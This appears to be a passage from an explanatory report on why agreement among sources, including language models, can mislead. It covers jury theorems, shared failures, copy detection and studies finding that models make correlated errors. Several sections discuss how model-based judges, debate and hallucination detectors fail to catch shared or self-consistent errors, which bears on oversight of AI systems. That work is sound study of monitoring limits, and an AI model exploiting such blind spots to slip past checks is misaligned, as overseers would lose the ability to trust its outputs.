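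The effective number also describes only the variance of an average, not how often the majority is right. In all three groups below, every source is right 80% of the time overall and r is 0.2, so the effective number has the same limit of 5. The groups differ only in how errors are spread between hard and easy questions. On any one question, the sources err independently.

| | Share of questions that are hard | Each source's accuracy on hard questions | Each source's accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy of a very large majority |
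|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4 in 9 | 60% | 96% | 100% |
| Group B | 1 in 21 | 0% | 84% | 95% |
| Group C | 1 in 6 | 40% | 88% | 83% |

With very many sources, the majority vote is right on questions that each source gets right more than half the time, and wrong on questions that each gets wrong more than half the time. Group A's hard questions only make its sources less certain, so adding votes fixes the problem. In groups B and C, adding votes makes the wrong answer win more reliably. The majority can also do worse than a single source. If a quarter of the questions were hard, and each source had 49% accuracy on those and 90% on the rest, a single source would be right about 80% of the time, but the majority vote of very many sources would be right only 75% of the time.

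Bay and Yearick describe the same limit for a single model. A vote among repeated samples selects the model's most common answer. When that answer is wrong, drawing more samples only makes the error look more certain. The correct answer may well be among the samples, but the vote will not select it.

### When unanimity becomes a warning

Suppose that in 5% of cases something misleads all n sources into giving the wrong answer. In the other 95%, each source is independently right with probability 0.8. If all n sources assert a claim, the strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the unanimous assertion is if the claim is true than if it is false.

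If the claim is true, all the sources will assert it only if nothing has misled them and each is right. If it is false, they will all assert it either because something misled them or because each happened to make the same mistake. Writing c for the probability of a common failure:

likelihood ratio = (1 − c) × 0.8ⁿ / [c + (1 − c) × 0.2ⁿ]

The last column of the table assumes that the claim was as likely to be true as false before anyone reported on it.

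| Sources that agree | Ratio with independent errors | Ratio with a 5% chance of common failure | Probability that the claim is true, with common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 3 | 64 | 8.4 | 89% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 2.0 | 67% |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 0.2 | 18% |

Agreement is the strongest evidence for a claim when there are three sources. From the fourth on, each source that agrees weakens the case, and from the fourteenth on, the agreement counts against the claim. If twenty independent sources were each 80% accurate, about four would usually disagree with the rest, and all twenty would be right only 1.2% of the time. A shared failure happens 5% of the time and always produces unanimity, so it is the more likely explanation when all twenty agree.

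Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied this effect with a hypothetical Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy. A chemical test gives the wrong origin 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from workshops that added the element the test detects to their clay, and those pots test positive for British origin 90% of the time wherever they were made. Each positive test up to the fifth makes a British origin more probable, to a peak of about 95%. Further positive tests suggest an adulterated pot, and the probability of a British origin falls back towards 50%. It does not fall below 50%, because adulteration makes the test uninformative about origin rather than misleading.

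They did the same calculation for police line-ups, using error rates from an experiment with a staged crime. Witnesses picked the culprit 52% of the time, and the researchers estimated that they would pick a given innocent suspect about 13% of the time. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect whether or not the suspect is guilty, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

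Gunn and colleagues note that under ancient Jewish law, a defendant in a capital case went free if all 23 judges of the Sanhedrin, a high court, voted to convict. The reason given in the Talmud was that a death sentence had to wait a day in the hope of new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues showed that the rule could make statistical sense, but they assumed the rates of biased trials rather than measuring them. Judges who talk to each other also do not vote independently.

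Unanimity is suspicious on hard questions, where competent people working separately would be expected to disagree sometimes. On easier questions, where each source is right 99% of the time, all twenty would agree on the truth in 82% of cases where nothing had misled them, and the ratio would be about 15 instead of 0.2. For example, the fact that every anatomy book says the heart is a muscle is no reason to doubt it.

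The model above is too strict because it assumes that a common failure always produces unanimity, so a single dissenter rules it out. Suppose each misled source still has a 5% chance of giving the right answer. The ratio is then about 0.6 for twenty unanimous sources, but about 310 for sixteen in favour and four against. Some disagreement can make a claim more credible because it shows that the sources were able to disagree.

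Better sources cannot remove the risk of common failure. Even if the sources erred only when something misled them all, the ratio would be (1 − c)/c, or 19 if c is 5%. Unanimous agreement cannot raise the ratio any higher at that failure rate, however many sources agree. A claim that began at odds of 1,000 to 1 against would still be about 50 to 1 against.

Repeated tests on a computer can also share an error. Gunn and colleagues consider a test for prime numbers in which a non-prime passes each round with a probability of at most one in four. In theory, enough rounds make a mistake as unlikely as anyone wants. But a stray memory error could make the program accept every number, and they estimate the chance of this over a month at about 2.6 in 10 trillion. That is more than 10²⁴ times the usual target error rate for the test, and extra rounds don't reduce it.

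### Jurors who share the same evidence

Sources misled by a common cause can still disagree. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, consider jurors who all see the same evidence and interpret it independently, with some random error. The truth affects their votes only through this evidence, which is sometimes misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

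Even once we know the truth, one juror's vote helps predict another's, so these votes are not conditionally independent. Someone who knew that the defendant was guilty and saw ten jurors vote to acquit would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. The votes are independent only once we also know the evidence.

Extra jurors average out the mistakes of interpretation but cannot improve the evidence. Dietrich and List proved that the accuracy of the majority therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If that is 95% and each juror interprets the evidence correctly 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio for n unanimous votes is:

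(0.95 × 4ⁿ + 0.05) / (0.05 × 4ⁿ + 0.95)

This gives a likelihood ratio of 3.3 for one juror, 14.7 for three and almost exactly 19 for ten or more. Starting from even odds, a ratio of 19 gives a 95% probability of guilt, so a court that required more than 95% could never convict on the votes alone. Dietrich and List point out that even ten million unanimous jurors would not be enough.

The limit is the same as for sources that are infallible unless something misleads them all, but here the ratio never falls. Jurors disagree just as much about misleading evidence as about good evidence, so their unanimity can't be used to tell which kind they saw. In the earlier model, the failure removed all disagreement. Scientists who independently interpret the same blurred photographs are like the jurors, and further agreement among them is redundant. But if scientists are expected to do separate experiments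 and some copy the textbook value instead, unusually little scatter in their results is a warning.

Voters' errors may well be independent once we account for every cause that affects several voters at once. But Condorcet's optimistic conclusion also requires each voter to be right more than half the time in every situation those causes create, including the ones where the evidence is misleading. *Jury Theorems* calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. Under the weaker assumption that voters do well more often than they do badly, larger groups are still more accurate, but their accuracy levels off below 100% unless there are no situations in which voters are usually wrong.

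The most promising exception is a group whose members each collect new evidence. If chemists run separate experiments to see whether a liquid contains a certain molecule, each experiment can add evidence, unless the experiments share a faulty instrument or method.

### Do coherent stories tend to be true?

Philosophers have studied a more general form of this problem. Coherentists hold that our beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. In 1946, C. I. Lewis compared this to unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Witnesses could tell many false stories but only one true one, so they are unlikely to agree unless they are telling the truth.

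For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible stories, all equally likely at first. Each witness tells the true one 10% of the time and otherwise picks a false one at random. If two witnesses agree, their story has a 92% chance of being true. Now suppose the witnesses are just as reliable and have not spoken to each other, but each repeats the same false rumour whenever they are wrong. Both tell the truth 1% of the time and both repeat the rumour 81% of the time, so a story they agree on has only a 1.2% chance of being true.

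Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, distinguish two claims in Lewis's work. The first is that agreement between independent reports raises the probability that they are true. The second is that it does so only if each report has some credibility of its own. BonJour, a later coherentist, rejected the second claim in 1985 and argued that agreement between independent witnesses was enough.

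Lewis was right if the reports are conditionally independent. The likelihood ratio for several reports is then the product of their individual ratios. A witness with no credibility is equally likely to assert a claim whether it is true or false, so each such report has a ratio of 1, and the product stays at 1 however many witnesses agree. Agreement therefore adds support only if the witnesses already have some credibility.

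Roche replies in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* that coherentists can accept the need for individually credible witnesses. Huemer, who had published an early version of the proof, later came to think it used the wrong definition of independence. His replacement, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, requires that, given the first witness's report, the second witness be more likely to make the same report if it is true than if it is false.

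That condition is useful for shared errors because it tests whether one more report would add anything, and it can be extended to longer runs of agreement. In the example with a 5% chance of common failure, once two sources have asserted a claim, a third will assert it with probability 80% if it is true and 65% if it is false. Once three have asserted it, the probabilities for a fourth are 80% and 89%. The fourth source fails the condition because it is more likely to agree if the claim is false, so the evidence starts to weaken with its report.

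### No measure of coherence always tracks truth

Even with credible, independent witnesses, another question remains: is a more coherent set of claims more likely to be true? Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) each proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee this. Their results assume that:

- the witnesses are individually credible and conditionally independent;
- a comparison between two sets of claims keeps the witnesses' reliability the same;
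- coherence depends only on how probable the claims and their combinations are, not on who reports them.

Bovens and Hartmann also held constant the initial probability that all the claims are true. They looked for two sets of three claims whose ranking reverses as the witnesses become more reliable, such as the two below. The middle columns give the initial probabilities that none, one, two or all three of the claims are false.

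| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true after reports by good witnesses | All true after reports by poor witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set S | 10% | 20% | 10% | 60% | 82% | 33% |
| Set T | 10% | 10% | 70% | 10% | 85% | 30% |

A good witness here is ten times as likely to assert a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a poor one is twice as likely. Each false claim therefore multiplies the probability of hearing all three reports by x, which is 0.1 for good witnesses and 0.5 for poor ones. If a₀, a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the four initial probabilities:

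probability that all are true = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

Set T is more likely to be true than set S if the witnesses are reliable, but less likely if they are unreliable. A coherence measure depends only on the claims, so it ranks the two sets the same way in both cases and must be wrong in one of them.

Olsson considered two witnesses who make the same claim and may or may not be reliable. Their agreement is stronger evidence when the claim is unlikely, because unreliable witnesses would seldom both happen to make it. But an unlikely claim also starts with a lower probability. Which effect is larger depends on how likely the witnesses are to be reliable. Olsson showed that, for any coherence measure that does not give all such agreement the same score, one can choose this likelihood so that the more coherent case is less probable. Olsson describes the two results as logically unrelated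 in *The Impossibility of Coherence*.

Some philosophers accept the results but argue that coherence is useful anyway. In computer simulations by Angere, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on coherentism, greater coherence usually went with a higher probability of truth for almost all the established measures. Olsson and Schubert found that coherence by some measures is a sign of reliable sources in a simple case, though Schubert later proved that no measure is a sign of reliability in every case. Others reject a premise of the results. Douven, Meijs and Schupbach have questioned which conditions a fair comparison should hold constant. This may be the most promising objection, but holding enough conditions constant would make the link between coherence and truth trivial.

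These results are less damaging to coherence-based truth discovery than they may sound. They do not contradict Condorcet, because a claim still becomes more probable when credible, independent sources agree on it. A method that usually works can also be worth using, as Angere's simulations suggest. The greater problem is that the method assumes sources are independent, and a shared error violates that assumption.

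### Can agreement show who is reliable?

The calculations so far took the sources' accuracy and their risk of failing together as given. Without an answer key, both would have to be estimated from the answers themselves. Three sources are enough to work out how accurate each one is, if their errors are independent.

In the simplest case, sources 1 and 2 are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, whatever the true answer is. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

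P(agree) = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If b = 2p − 1 measures how far a source is from guessing, this becomes 2P(agree) − 1 = b₁b₂. Suppose sources 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then b₁b₂ = 0.48, b₁b₃ = 0.32 and b₂b₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives b₁² = 0.64, so b₁ = 0.8 and source 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for source 2 and 70% for source 3.

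But b₁ could also be −0.8. The three sources would then be right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time and would agree just as often. The same ambiguity prevents CCS from identifying which of its two groups of statements is true. Researchers usually resolve it by assuming that most sources do better than guessing.

The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979. Their model gives each source two unknown rates: how often it answers yes when the truth is yes, and how often it answers yes when the truth is no. The share of questions whose true answer is yes is also unknown. In the model, sources answer independently given the truth. A computer alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating each source's rates, as in the truth-discovery methods that Li, Gao and colleagues surveyed.

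Three yes-no sources can produce eight patterns of answers. The frequencies of the patterns add up to one, so only seven are independent, which is just enough to estimate the model's seven unknowns. Two sources give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns. Medical researchers use the same idea, called latent class models, to judge diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens* found that with only two tests for wound infections, many sets of error rates fitted almost equally well, so the researchers relied on a model with three tests.

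If the errors may be correlated, each pair of sources adds two unknowns, one for questions whose true answer is yes and one for those whose true answer is no.

| Yes-no sources | Observable frequencies | Unknowns with conditional independence | Unknowns with correlated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 21 | 111 |

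With many sources, the data seem plentiful only because the last column assumes that errors are correlated in pairs and in no other way. If errors can depend on each other in any way, the unknowns always outnumber the frequencies by more than two to one. Estimating the unknowns therefore requires assuming a particular kind of dependence, and the data may not show whether that assumption is right.

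In 2004, the statisticians Albert and Dodd compared models that explain agreement between tests in different ways. In one, patients differ in some unobserved way that affects all the tests, such as how severe their disease is. In another, some patients are such clear cases that every test gets them right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of diagnostic studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that such models can give substantially different estimates of the tests' accuracy, yet are usually very hard to tell apart from the test results when there are ten tests or fewer.

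### Finding what the sources have in common

Adding sources does not help if all of them depend on the same flawed authority. Suppose many people answer yes-no questions from a textbook that is right 70% of the time. Each person reports the textbook's answer correctly 90% of the time, and their slips are independent. Each person is then right 66% of the time, which is 0.9 × 0.7 (correct reports of right answers) plus 0.1 × 0.3 (slips that happen to correct the textbook).

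Any two readers agree on 82% of the questions, which is exactly how often two independent sources with 90% accuracy would agree. The Dawid-Skene method would therefore estimate the readers' accuracy at 90% and return the textbook's answers as the truth. Adding a thousand readers would make the estimate more precise but not more accurate. A statistical check for correlated errors would also find nothing, because the readers' answers are independent once we know what the textbook says. The method has found that the textbook's answers explain why the readers agree, but nothing in the readers' answers shows whether the textbook is right.

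Shared errors typically make sources look more accurate than they are. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of laboratory tests for a gene variant, notes that a general pattern of positive correlation between the tests would have this effect. The researchers found no convincing evidence of such correlation in their data, and they cite other work in which it was reasonable to assume independence. That assumption is easiest to defend when the tests work in different ways.

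In practice, researchers sensibly supplement the pattern of agreement with outside knowledge about how the sources work. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding in advance which tests are likely to err together, for example because they measure the same substance in the blood. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* compared four ways of finding pneumonia cases, including diagnostic codes and X-ray reports, using prior estimates of each one's accuracy and trying models in which particular pairs could err together.

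### Detecting copies

Sometimes the pattern of answers reveals a common origin. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives examples of false reports that spread across the web, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs. A majority vote would count every copy as independent evidence. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, presents a way to find the copiers and give their copied values less weight.

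A shared mistake is the main clue that one source copied another. Suppose that two websites are each right 80% of the time and that each item has 100 equally likely wrong values. If the websites are independent, the probability that they give the same wrong value for an item is only 0.04%. If one copies the other completely, it is 20%, or 500 times as high. A shared correct value is much weaker evidence, since its probability is 64% without copying and 80% with it. Similarly, an unusual spelling mistake that appears in two students' essays is much better evidence of copying than a correct spelling they share.

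Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that copying is widespread in data from online databases and that allowing for it can significantly improve the results of truth discovery. Allowing for copying works less well for yes-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. Two independent sources, each 80% accurate, would both give that answer 4% of the time, so copying makes a shared error only five times as likely.

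The method also has to identify wrong values before it can treat them as signs of copying. It estimates the true values and the copying together, using each estimate to improve the other. This can work if some independent sources give the right value, or if the copiers share mistakes on other items where better sources contradict them. If every source gives the same false value and nothing else reveals the copying, the method will accept the value as true and treat the agreement as normal for good sources.

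## Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A vote among language models works best if the models tend to make different mistakes. Researchers can check this using questions with known answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford's HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

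On average, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on HELM. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

However, models that err independently can still agree more often than random picking would predict, because test writers include tempting wrong options. Suppose three wrong options attract 70%, 20% and 10% of all mistakes. When two such models are both wrong, they would choose the same option 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Some of the agreement may therefore come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. The cause makes little difference to a majority vote, because the tempting option gets the votes either way.

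Models also converge on wrong answers when questions aren't multiple-choice. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 200 answers from each model to each of 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. When a model's most common answer was wrong, that answer made up 65% to 87% of its wrong answers, depending on the model. When several models got a problem wrong, they converged on the same wrong answer 53% of the time. On a harder competition, AIME, the most common wrong answer made up only 20% to 63% of the wrong ones. Scattered errors like these are easier to outvote (*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, 2026).

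In the HELM data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all the questions. Under the logic of copy detection, this is strong evidence that the two models have a common origin. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them, so someone counting them as separate votes would have had no warning that they might not be independent.

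### Why accurate models share more errors

Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of two models predict how often they agree when both are wrong. On HELM, they estimate that two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of the questions both get wrong. This rises to 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face questions.

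Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. It subtracts the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option if each answers according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement is that probability for two independent models with the same accuracy as the real ones, whose mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. If both models are right 80% of the time on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is about 0.42. A similarity of zero means they agree no more than independent models would.

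Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks.

Neither paper establishes why different models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that models develop similar internal representations, which is one possible explanation. Another is that better models have stopped making random errors, so most of their remaining mistakes are on questions that mislead every model. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, which counts against difficulty as the main explanation. That finding doesn't rule out misleading questions, though, because a question can be hard without leading every model to the same wrong answer.

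Mistakes in the answer key would have a similar effect, because accurate models would all be marked wrong for giving the right answer. This matters most for the best models, which make few genuine errors. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. The three averaged 92% accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

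If 5% of the reference labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 3.3% of the pairs, the judges would appear to be 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.56, even though their real errors were uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues report that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed the correlation. However, they ran that check on their weaker judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

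Wrong labels probably don't fully explain the shared errors. If 5% of the labels were wrong, these leading models' errors should also have had a correlation of about 0.1 with the weaker judges' errors, but the measured correlation was 0.07. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the three leading judges averaged 71% accuracy and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, so voting slightly reduced accuracy.

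### Shared errors in numerical estimates

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked models for numbers instead of giving them multiple-choice options. They put 529 questions about quantities that people can only estimate to 15 models, which ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and collected 2.51 million answers. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high had an error of +1 and one ten times too low had an error of −1.

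Each error can then be split into three parts:

error = the model's overall bias + its usual error on that question + the variation of the single answer

Averaging repeated answers can reduce only the last part. The middle part accounted for about 91% of the variance in errors in the typical model, so averaging 30 answers from one model typically reduced its error by only 1.7%. If each answer had been as likely to be too high as too low, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

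Different models also tended to err on the same questions in the same direction. All of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, so their answers were skewed towards about a million. Even with this common trend removed, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.60 to 0.69. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions had little effect on the models' average errors. None of the 4,928 mixtures of models did significantly better than a team drawn from the best single model.

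A high correlation between errors is harder to interpret for forecasts. Ideal forecasters with the same information would all give the same probabilities, so a surprising outcome would produce the same error in each. Their errors would be perfectly correlated even though none of them had made a mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. A correlation that high means that asking a second model adds little, but it doesn't show that the models make the same mistakes.

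### Models that judge or advise other models

Developers often use one language model to grade another. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark various models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also tend to be more similar to a good judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

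For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the researchers had the answer key, Qwen2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

Shared mistakes can produce this bias without any preference for familiar answers. Kim and colleagues chose one model as the judge and used its answers as the answer key for the others. A wrong answer earned a mark whenever the judge had made the same mistake, so weaker models looked better than they were. A model more accurate than the judge looked worse than it was, because it lost marks on questions that it got right and the judge got wrong.

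Models can also make each other's errors worse through conversation. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave 12 models answers that supposedly came from a tool or another source, such as a calculator reporting 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct answer is 127). Across more than ten million trials, models adopted a wrong answer more readily if they were already prone to that mistake. A source whose errors resembled the model's own therefore did more harm than one that made random errors equally often.

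Debate between models is a common way to try to correct errors. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, the models answered alone, then revised their answers twice after seeing their teammates'. This reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the error they shared almost unchanged. Someone who saw only the final answers would have found them much more convincing than the first ones, though they were hardly more accurate.

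### What fifteen models gain by voting

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web access on 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

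Voting across the 15 models was almost ten percentage points more accurate than choosing one at random, which would give an average accuracy of 74.6%. Manrique and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. The vote beat 11 of the models and lost to the other four, which someone without an answer key might not have been able to identify. Correlated errors still limited the gain, since 15 independent models with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98%.

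The figure of 98.4% is little evidence that the models collectively knew the answers. If 15 people each guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

Two other details slightly weaken the result. Manrique and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the 87%. If it includes questions that only one model got wrong, those would count as perfect agreement. Some of the hardest questions were also defective. Two of the ten hardest asked about a government resolution that the models had not been given, and another offered an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

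The models' answers grouped more by accuracy than by company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But this comparison counted agreement on right answers, and two models as accurate as Opus and Gemini must agree on at least 77% of the questions even if they never make the same mistake.

### Answers more popular than predicted

A majority vote does not use what voters know about each other. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed asking people both to vote and to predict how others will vote. Its Surprisingly Popular rule selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, even if it is not the most common answer.

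Suppose 100 people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Sixty wrongly say yes and expect 90% of the group to say yes. Forty know that the capital is Harrisburg and say no, but they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is:

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% = 82%

Only 60% said yes, so "yes" was less popular than predicted and "no" was more popular. The rule correctly selects "no", while a majority vote would have selected "yes".

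The rule works here because an informed minority knows the right answer and expects most people to get it wrong. The uninformed majority does not know about this minority, so it overestimates support for its own answer. Prelec and colleagues proved that, in an idealised model of how people vote and predict, the rule selects the answer best supported by the available evidence. They also proved that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always do this.

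In experiments, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions. It cut errors by 48% on questions about state capitals, but by only 14% on a set of general-knowledge questions.

Prelec and colleagues note that the best-supported answer can still be false if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. Suppose that in 1955 every biologist had said that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and had predicted on average that 99% of colleagues would agree. The actual vote for 48 would have been 100%, making it surprisingly popular, so the rule would have selected the wrong answer. The rule can correct a majority's error only if a minority knows the right answer.

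### Testing the rule on language models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested whether groups of language models contain such a minority. They used five models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and drew 25 samples per question from each model at each of two temperatures, which control how random the output is. Besides answering, the models stated their confidence or predicted what percentage of language models would say yes. The researchers compared five rules:

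- the majority vote;
- the single most confident answer;
- votes weighted by confidence;
- votes weighted by predicted popularity;
- the Surprisingly Popular rule.

None of them consistently beat a single sample, either within one model or across all five. The table gives accuracy on 100 factual yes-no questions from the BoolQ benchmark and 35 yes-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard expert questions.

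| Model | BoolQ, one sample | BoolQ, majority | BoolQ, Surprisingly Popular | Expert, one sample | Expert, majority | Expert, Surprisingly Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61% | 61% | 60% | 27% | 29% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74% | 80% | 80% | 10% | 12% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80% | 80% | 82% | 12% | 9% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75% | 77% | 76% | 28% | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen3 235B | 70% | 70% | 72% | 21% | 20% | 25% |

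With 100 questions, each BoolQ accuracy has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the experiment could have missed real gains of a few points. On another 100 questions, about events after the models' training data ended, every rule did about as well as guessing.

On the expert questions, all the models did far worse than a coin toss. When the researchers pooled the models and chose the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer, they were right 80% of the time. An appendix nevertheless describes the surprisingly popular rule as giving large gains on these questions, which could be true only if majority vote did even worse.

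These 35 questions are not a fair sample of hard questions, because the exam's makers discarded questions that leading models of the time answered correctly. A yes-no question therefore tended to survive only if those models got it wrong, and other models that share their errors would score below 50%. Such a score is good evidence that errors carry over from one model to another, but it does not mean that people should generally bet against a consensus of models.

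Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also tested whether models agree when there is no correct answer. They gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D after each. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa adjusts for how often each model picks each letter, so two models would not score higher just because both often pick B. Some pairs of models still reached 0.35.

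Shared factual knowledge cannot explain this agreement, so the models must have responded to the same features of the strings, perhaps by picking a letter that appeared in them. The test does not measure how much such habits contribute to mistakes on real questions, which shared misinformation could also cause.

*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the version of the paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, recommends treating agreement among models as a possible sign that a question needs checking, rather than as proof that the models are right. This advice would be hard to apply on its own, because models also agree on easy questions that they get right.

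### When one model repeats its mistake

Sampling one model many times can expose an error if the answers vary. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a detector on this idea. It samples about ten answers to a question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then:

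semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If six of ten answers have one meaning and four have another, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If all ten share one meaning, it is zero, and the method treats the answer as reliable. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy scored 0.79 for detecting wrong answers, while a version that ignored meaning scored 0.69. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5.

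The method misses errors that a model makes consistently. Its creators designed it to detect arbitrary errors, such as when a model names a drug's target correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. They say it does not help when a model has learned a common misconception.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. They counted these errors on science and trivia questions in two model families, Qwen2.5 (3 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

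They then tested four kinds of detector on answers from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives average scores over the four models and both sets of questions. For the probes in the table, they trained on one set and tested on the other.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Model's own judgement of its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
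| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than guessing on self-consistent errors. This almost follows from the definition, since these errors do not vary in meaning across samples, while some right answers do. The drop for the probe is more informative because the probe does not use repeated samples. A model's activations apparently distinguish right answers from self-consistent errors less clearly than from inconsistent ones.

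Tan and colleagues found that the two models rarely made the same consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. For this reason, they built the combined detector by feeding the first model's answer to a second model and training another probe on the second model's activations.

That figure and the much higher agreement that Kim and colleagues found measure different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which Qwen made such an error, including those that the much larger Llama model answered correctly. If Llama had been wrong on a fifth of all these questions and had repeated Qwen's error on half of that fifth, the figure would have been 10%.

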